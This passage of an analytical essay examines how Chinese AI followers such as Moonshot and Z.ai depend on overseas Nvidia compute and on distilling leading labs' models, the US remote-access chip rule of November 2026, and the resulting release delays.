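A week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company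 wants to sell more of them, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Others noted that the government had published little to justify its claims.

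Given Xian's dates, Fable 5 can't be the source of most of Kimi K3's abilities, but it could have contributed to late improvements. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1 would take at most 7 × 10²² operations, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's final run. With the chips DeepSeek used for V3, Moonshot could have done it in little more than a day. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier Claude models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

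The accusation about chips is more relevant to how much compute a follower needs. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, The Information later reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, the follower that came closest to the frontier in mid-2026 used a large supply of the same kind of hardware as the leaders, though nobody has published an estimate of how large.

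### The rule of 19 November 2026

Using American chips in another country was not necessarily illegal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export. A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping them required a licence, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

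A new rule largely closed this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) described it as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. This applies wherever the data centre is.

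The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Cornelißen equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that work as one system share a single limit.

DeepSeek could have repeated V3's final training run on 750 H100s in about five months, if it used them as efficiently as its H800s. V4 Pro took three times as many operations and would have needed 15 months. The rule therefore leaves a follower enough rented compute in one place to train an older model or run many experiments, but not enough for a competitive final run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had over 2,000 times as much compute as 750 H100s provide.

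According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is relevant to what Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand.

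Chinese followers may still have a good deal of compute at home. *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole for Nvidia chips* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that is enough to power about a million H100s. All of China's users would have to share them, whereas OpenAI had 1.7 million to itself. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and serve users from abroad.

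The rule might also help leaders directly. Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Any capacity that moved from followers to leaders would widen the compute gap between them.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The same Business Times article carried a Reuters report that the restrictions were slowing two of the strongest followers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed the leaders' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation for the delay, and said the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

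Moonshot, which rents compute abroad for training, expected that losing all of it would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. If development time were inversely proportional to compute, a doubling of the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's useful compute was overseas.

Longer gaps between releases raise a follower's average lag even if each new model is equally close to the frontier when it comes out. Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by about three months at release. With a major release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release, for an average of six. With a major release every twelve months, the average would be nine. These averages leave out smaller releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shorten the lag between major ones. They also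 assume that Moonshot could still get within three months of the frontier each time, which would be harder with less compute.

These events are an imperfect natural experiment on what followers depend on, because two of their inputs became scarcer at nearly the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the U.S. government and American laboratories clamping down together. If GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, nobody will be able to tell from the date alone how much of the delay was due to missing chips.

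The rule is unlikely to be the main reason why Z.ai missed a November target, because existing data-centre services may continue until February. The safeguards came earlier and are a more likely cause. However, some providers may have dropped Chinese customers early, and SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that depends on a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

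GLM-5.5 might also have been late without any restrictions. It has four times as many parameters as the model behind Z.ai's previous releases, and a first attempt at a new scale often goes wrong. Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, said before April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, so a slower pace afterwards would not necessarily be due to the new measures.

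All the accounts of delay come from unnamed people, and the companies have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Z.ai's shareholders may forgive a delay more readily if the US government caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from the impression that their safeguards work. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately reply to Reuters.

The restrictions delayed Z.ai's largest project but did not stop its releases. It released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, three days before the report. Z.ai built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models with two or three trillion. Z.ai has made generous comparisons before, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 gave less favourable results. But if the claim is even partly right, a follower under pressure found a way to progress without a bigger model.

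Both companies are also looking for substitutes. Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot is trying to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also covers European data centres, so renting there will help Moonshot only if it stays below the limit or gets a licence. Because the companies differ in this way, 2027 may provide better evidence than 2026 on whether overseas compute or access to the leaders' models matters more. If compute matters more, Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai after February, but if access does, Z.ai's own data centre should give it little protection.

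### When leaders keep their best models back

Constantin reports, citing a person familiar with Moonshot, that the company also began distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use. The same person said the safeguards had still slowed Moonshot's work.

The leading developers' models may be about equally capable. In spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on the Epoch AI index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. When the leaders are this close, a follower needs access to only one of their models. If only one leader protects its models, followers mainly lose access to the abilities that no other available model has.

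A leader can go further and offer its strongest model only to selected customers, or keep it for its own use, which Ho lists among the limits on distillation. The follower could then learn only from the models that leaders still sell to it, and those would always be some months old.

Revenue from customers covered Anthropic's whole compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. A company that sells its best model to fewer people has less to spend on the next one, and it may lose customers to rivals that do sell theirs. Companies can give up open-weight releases more easily because these bring in less money. Meta argued for open-weight releases in 2024 but offered Muse Spark only as a service, and it has said that open versions of its newer models will come eventually. Followers have lost a strong model to build on, though they can still pay to query it.

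Withholding a model also does not hide that it exists. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it announced that the model could build complete exploits. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched that ability five months later. Z.ai may have learned from other models in the meantime, including Fable 5, but like the academics who built RoseTTAFold, it knew from an announcement what to aim for.
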